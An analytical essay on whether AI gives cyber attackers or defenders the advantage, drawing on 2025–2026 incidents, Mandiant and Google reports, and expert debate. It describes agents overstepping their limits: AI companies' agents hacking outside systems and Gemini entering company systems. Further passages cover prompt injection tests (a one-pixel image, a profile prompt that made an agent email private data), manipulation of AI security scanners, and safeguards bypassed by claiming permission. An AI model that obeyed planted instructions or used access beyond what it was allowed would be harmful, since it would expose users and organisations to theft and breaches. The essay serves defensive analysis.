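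But the trial only showed that the rules catch that piece of malware. It didn't show how often they would trigger during ordinary office work, and false alarms are half of Epp's point. The context deSouza describes should make ambiguous signals easier to judge, though neither he nor Google has published figures on how much. Epp's argument is therefore strong for triage but weaker for writing detection rules or finding software flaws.

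Epp's remedy is to take people "completely out of the loop". He cited an attack in which stolen credentials led to full control of a cloud account within eight minutes, with signs that the attacker had used AI. But if defensive signals are ambiguous, as he argues, acting on all of them automatically will do a lot of damage. In the triage example, it would mean responding to about 200 harmless alerts a day, and perhaps cutting off 200 innocent employees, to stop 9 or 10 intruders.

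### Do fast attacks need an AI defense?

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects the idea that only AI can stop attacks at "machine speed". Automated attacks were already fast in 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable system in under 10 minutes. Breakout times were also falling steadily before ChatGPT came out.

Hutchins would rather companies made an intruder's next step impossible, which works however fast the attacker is. Windows can keep passwords in a protected area that an intruder on the machine can't read. It can also give every computer a different administrator password, so one stolen password doesn't open the rest. Firewalls can stop employees' computers from connecting to each other, which they rarely need to do.

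Some alerts, such as one for a program stealing passwords from memory, are almost never false. Hutchins says these should automatically trigger cutting off the machine and locking the user's account. Almost all endpoint security software can already do this without generative AI. Restoring access to an employee locked out by mistake is easier than undoing a ransomware attack. This is close to Betz's standard of decisions that people can quickly reverse.

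The main difficulty with this advice is that companies have had it for years and many haven't followed it. Epp agrees with the principles but says they work only when a company applies them everywhere, because AI is good at finding the one place the company missed. AI may help companies find those places first, as in the ticket reviews Mandiant described. Preventive controls are also less effective against an attacker who logs in as a real employee. Voice phishing, in which an attacker persuades someone by phone to give them access, started 11 percent of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data.

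Hutchins is less convincing when he says that attackers are hardly using AI. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* endorses his recommendations but objects that he accepts the breakout times in CrowdStrike's report while dismissing the same report's figure for AI-enabled attacks. He also wrote before Google published its October report on attackers' agent frameworks.

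His practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. Hutchins accepts that faster triage would reduce attackers' success if it stayed accurate, so the dispute is largely about what a company should pay for first. Hutchins has the better case for a company that hasn't set up automatic quarantine or separate administrator passwords. Google sells the agents, so it has an interest in companies buying them first.

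### The risks Carmakal sees in AI agents

On theCUBE, Carmakal said companies were working out how to manage AI agents' identities, meaning the accounts and permissions they use. He called an agent "a little bit of a hybrid of both" a person and a machine, because it behaves somewhat like a person but runs continuously. He said an agent needs access to the right information "but not too much access", since some models still hallucinate and do things nobody intended. In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed its Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests.

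A triage agent needs to read records from across the company, but it doesn't need permission to delete them. If it can also disable accounts, a mistake or an attacker who hijacks it could lock out the whole staff.

Carmakal also said that his red teams, specialists who attack a client's systems with permission, were finding "pretty basic vulnerabilities" in most of the custom AI applications they tested. The teams got the applications to reveal information they shouldn't have, and broke into the infrastructure behind them. Mandiant's March report describes several such tests. In one, the team hid instructions in a one-pixel image, which a person couldn't see but the model read and followed. Planting commands in material that an AI system reads is called prompt injection. In another test, the team planted a prompt in a user's profile that made an AI agent email the team private data whenever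 the user logged in.

Real attackers have also exploited companies' trust in AI tools. In the September edition of the report, Mandiant (2026) described an attacker who hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a package the attacker had poisoned. Once the package was installed, the attacker stole credentials and spread a worm through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories.

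AI security tools are also exposed to prompt injection, because they have to read whatever an intruder leaves behind. Mandiant reported that a group called TeamPCP had used it to manipulate AI-based security scanners. If an attacker did the same to a triage agent, the agent might dismiss the alert that would have revealed the intrusion.

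## Whether the lead survives attackers' use of AI agents

When Carmakal told ITPro in April 2025 that AI hadn't meaningfully helped anyone break into an organization, attackers were using it mainly for small jobs. According to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025), Anthropic reported in August that a criminal had used its Claude model to get into networks, collect credentials, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand. In November, Anthropic disclosed a larger operation by spies.

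### The espionage campaign of 2025

A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to Digital Forensics Magazine's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*. People made the strategic decisions, such as whether to exploit a flaw. The group breached a handful of its targets and searched them for credentials and sensitive data. Anthropic then disrupted the campaign, which it was well placed to do because the attackers depended on its model.

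The group mostly used ordinary security-testing tools, so AI mainly gave it more labor. If staff time was the bottleneck and Claude saved 80 to 90 percent of it, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic later compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. All of them fit the catalogue, but it had no entries for the behaviors that determine how fast and how widely the most dangerous attackers can work.

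The security company ReliaQuest notes that Anthropic's claims met with some skepticism. Outsiders can't easily check the 80 to 90 percent figure. It also measures how much of the work AI did rather than how difficult that work was, and the decisions people kept may have been the hardest part.

Even a handful of breaches is an exception to Carmakal's claim, though a small one compared with the thousand or more incidents Mandiant handles in a year. For 2025 as a whole, Mandiant still attributed "the vast majority of successful intrusions" to human and systemic failures. But that doesn't rule out a role for AI, because an agent that gets in through an unpatched server also exploits a human failure.

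### The zero-day of May 2026

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals were planning to use it against many targets at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, and it let an intruder who had a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login. Google alerted the tool's maker and says its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

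Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit itself because it didn't have the criminals' prompts. The code had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google was highly confident that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, and didn't believe the model was Gemini. People planned the campaign, but it isn't known how they divided the technical work with the AI.

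The tool's developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. A flaw like this doesn't make a program crash, and Mandiant's Czarniak considered such flaws hard for an agent to confirm. Google's researchers thought the best models were getting better at noticing such contradictions but still struggled with complicated permissions in business software. If the researchers are right, attackers and defenders will both be able to use AI on more kinds of software than browsers and operating systems.

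This case supports Carmakal's view better than the espionage campaign does, because a defender learned of the attack in time. But Google can only report the exploits it finds.

### Attack frameworks in the autumn of 2026

Google's next examples involved agent frameworks, programs that coordinate several AI agents and give them tools. In a case from the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organization's cloud systems and used them to run a mass credential theft campaign. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions, and planned, built and ran the whole campaign in under six hours, according to ITPro. Google described the case in a September report that drew partly on Mandiant's investigations (CyberInsider, 2026). At that point, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

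On October 30, Mandiant and Google Threat Intelligence Group described recent intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar frameworks, which are made for authorized security testing. They called the intrusions "highly-automated", a term that allows for some human involvement. ARTEX's author had withdrawn it on October 8, but the FBI warned that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, so some would-be intruders may have exposed themselves.

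The first case without a person in the loop came on November 16. Google had found a framework it called exploit_agent on a server that its Russian-speaking operators had left exposed. The framework compared popular web software before and after each patch to identify the flaw that had been fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) says AI ran the attack from end to end. Google's quoted wording is slightly narrower and refers to the automation of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". People had still built the framework and connected it to AI models.

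Some of the attacks evidently worked, because the server held data stolen from victims. The operators seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google didn't disclose how many organizations they had breached, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). It also isn't clear that anyone stopped the operation, since Google found it through the operators' carelessness. The framework targeted flaws that already had patches, so a customer who installed them quickly enough was safe from it.

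Other attackers automated only parts of their work. One used a framework called CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and another spent more than a month scanning organizations in Asia with a customized version of a tool called PentAGI.

A campaign against PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, may be the strongest challenge to Carmakal's 2025 claim. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that researchers used AI to write working exploits for two PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers hit hundreds of organizations with exploits that the monitoring company GreyNoise believes they wrote with AI. In one case they gained administrator control of the network within minutes. If GreyNoise is right, AI helped attackers get into organizations on a large scale, which Carmakal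 had not seen in 2025.

### How common these attacks are

Symantec has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most of them in September. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes one. The attackers were at first working by hand on the retailer's web server. They made typing mistakes, and security software blocked every malicious program they tried to run. The next day they submitted about 50 long, error-free scripts in two hours. They reached a second server about 10 minutes after first examining monitoring software that they seemed not to know.

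Symantec was highly confident that the attackers had used AI because some of the scripts contained comments that read like a model reasoning about earlier results. It was moderately confident, based on the pauses between commands, that a person was copying text between the AI and the server. It saw no data theft or encryption, though the attackers took credentials that could have helped them prepare a ransomware attack.

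On that server, AI helped attackers who were already inside. Carmakal's claim, read literally, is about breaking in, so this case doesn't contradict it, but the distinction would matter little to the retailer. The attackers' infrastructure also overlapped with that of two intrusions in July and August that showed no sign of AI, so the same people may have started using AI between August and September.

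Researchers at Cisco's Talos security group used a more direct source, the prompt logs that AI applications leave on attackers' computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that attackers' use of AI is "exploding". They used it to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and look for vulnerabilities. The models' safeguards did little to stop them, and attackers often only had to claim they had permission. When one model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored one.

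Skill still made a large difference. Novices built tools that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them, while experts built sophisticated ones. This finding fits Carmakal's dismissal of AI "super malware" in the hands of ordinary criminals better than it fits his claim that AI added little to break-ins, because experts are the most likely to succeed at break-ins.

Neither source shows what share of attacks involve AI. Symantec reports dozens of cases but gives no total for comparison, and part of the September increase could come from investigators getting better at recognizing the signs of AI use. Talos has logs only from attackers who made mistakes, so its sample probably overrepresents careless attackers.

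Investigators' cases are also a biased sample, because somebody has to notice an attack first. Mandiant's clients found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of its 2025 investigations, outsiders told them in 34 percent, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14 percent. Automated frameworks leave noisy traces, which could make AI attacks more likely to become cases. Failed attempts rarely become cases, and government operations may be missing too. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) points out that public reporting has often lagged behind what states can do, though he expects a smaller lag with AI because private companies develop most of it.

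Counts of attackers' AI use are also likely to be too low, because it leaves few signs in a victim's logs. If attackers used AI in 40 of 100 cases but left recognizable signs in only a quarter of those, investigators would report 10 percent. If the attackers then started deleting the comments from their code, the reported figure would fall even if they used AI just as often.

Mandiant does not appear to have published the share of its 2026 cases in which AI mattered. That figure would be the most direct update to Carmakal's 2025 claim, especially if Mandiant separated cases where AI made a break-in possible from those where it saved the attacker a little time. Sophos, a security company with more than 625,000 customers, gives a general impression in *AI Security 2026* (2026), which finds that AI speeds up familiar operations for both attackers and defenders, with limited evidence of entirely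 new kinds of attack.

### Who has the better models

On theCUBE in April 2026, Carmakal said the aim was to fix software "before the adversaries have the ability to find those same vulnerabilities". This plan depends on defenders having better models than attackers for long enough to make the fixes. Carmakal expected attackers to build, steal or copy equivalent models eventually.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) how far models that anyone can download trail the leading ones. A gap of that size would give defenders roughly 200 days after a leading model arrives before an equally capable one can be downloaded. However, the gap may be smaller. CyberScoop's July opinion piece *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) called limits on access a temporary solution. In a passage that OODA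 Loop reproduced, it cited early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might already match the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity.

Suppose defenders find a flaw with a new model on day 0, the vendor releases a patch on day 60, and a customer installs it on day 90. Attackers who get a comparable model on day 200 are too late to find the flaw in that customer's software. If a backlog delays the patch until day 190 and the customer installs it on day 220, the attackers have 20 days to find the flaw.

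Even the faster customer is at risk between day 60 and day 90, because attackers can work from the patch, as exploit_agent did, and don't need a model good enough to discover the flaw. Google's researchers think working from patches may be a more efficient use of AI for attackers than hunting for zero-days. The defenders' lead in models therefore protects customers mostly before the patch comes out.

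Many attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models. The spies behind the 2025 campaign used Claude, and exploit_agent ran on several leading models as well as some that its operators hosted. Google has found criminals opening accounts automatically to abuse free trials, and selling stolen access to paid AI services. Others ran AI on hijacked company cloud accounts, and some of the victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a day. None of these people had to build, steal or copy a model, so Carmakal's claim about access holds at best for models that developers release only to selected defenders, and only if those defenders keep their access secure. The kind of intervention that disrupted the 2025 espionage campaign is also impossible when attackers host their own models.

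### The case that attackers gain more

Heather Adkins of Google, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier wrote in October 2025 that the balance had long favored attackers and that AI could tip it completely. They argued that an agent only has to excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful, even if it is no better than a human expert. As AI reduces the skill, cost and time an attack requires, average criminals can do what only experts could before. Defenders have also relied on time to patch after a flaw becomes public, and the three thought that time was gone.

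Some of their evidence applies equally to defense. They cited XBOW, an AI company that topped a US leaderboard for reporting flaws to the owners of the affected systems, and teams in a government competition that found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Exploit_agent and the PaperCut campaign, which both came later, support their argument better.

Adkins and her coauthors agree with Carmakal that defenders should use AI to find flaws first. They imagined developers eventually finding and repairing flaws automatically before release, and customers patching running software without waiting for the vendor. Such patches would shorten the dangerous period after disclosure, but they might be wrong or incompatible, and it's unclear who would be liable. They called all this speculation, whereas Carmakal says defenders already have the advantage. Schneier was more hopeful about flaw-finding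 in his 2026 essay.

Withers, writing a month before Adkins and her coauthors, started from a position closer to Carmakal's. He thought AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because it let them monitor huge networks and respond quickly. He then set out three conditions that could reverse this.

The first is cost. If the best results require a lot of computing, defenders may not be able to afford them for everything they protect. For example, a company with 1,000 programs would pay $1 million to search them all at $1,000 each, while an attacker could search ten for $10,000 and might need only one flaw. But a vendor can search a widely used program once for all its customers, so the problem is worst for software a company writes for itself. The price of a given level of ability is also falling quickly, although Withers expected the newest models to stay expensive and to keep improving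 when run for longer.

His second condition is automation of an entire attack. Sophisticated operations can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard for a government to time them to a military campaign. Full automation would remove that obstacle. It could also let an agent work inside a victim's network without the regular contact with its operators that defenders look for. Exploit_agent partly meets this condition, but it works only on known flaws in web software, which is far from running a covert campaign inside a well-defended network.

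The third is unreliable AI, which hurts defenders more than attackers. After PHP, a programming language used on many websites, received two patches on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. An attacker can discard the exploits that fail and use one that works, but a vendor that ships one bad patch may break its customers' systems. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers will press the advantage in 2026* (2025), Kara Sprague, chief executive of the bug-reporting company HackerOne, said attackers had gained the advantage in 2025 largely because they could adopt AI without corporate approvals and testing.

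Withers said he gave these dangers more space because of how serious they would be, not necessarily because the evidence for them was stronger. He agreed with Carmakal about who was benefiting at the time but was less willing to assume this would last. Since then, the second and third conditions have partly come true.

### Whether established controls are enough

Several security experts told CyberScoop in September 2026 that familiar methods could largely contain the threat from AI agents. They were responding mainly to incidents in which AI companies' own agents had hacked into outside systems, rather than to criminals' use of agents. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne says the incidents are serious but don't support predictions of doom. Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, recommends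 monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and watching for unusual behavior, which is similar to Carmakal's advice on agent identities.

Criminals won't limit their own agents' permissions, so only some of this applies to attackers' agents. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that the most capable models couldn't copy themselves across the internet because they need machines that are practically supercomputers. That requirement would also hinder a criminal who stole such a model. It would hinder a government with its own data centers less, and it doesn't stop attackers from running smaller open-weight models.

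The autumn attacks support these experts better than their own examples do. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. Patching and restricting access still work against those attacks. At the US retailer, ordinary security software stopped everything the intruders tried until they brought in AI. Hutchins likewise trusts preventive controls more than AI defenses.

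These experts share Carmakal's view that the danger is manageable, but they trust controls that organizations could have adopted years ago more than better AI for defenders. Their position could hold even if attackers had equally good models, as long as organizations applied the controls consistently. Detection may become harder, though. Google expects attackers' frameworks to improve and to leave fewer of the noisy traces that now expose them.
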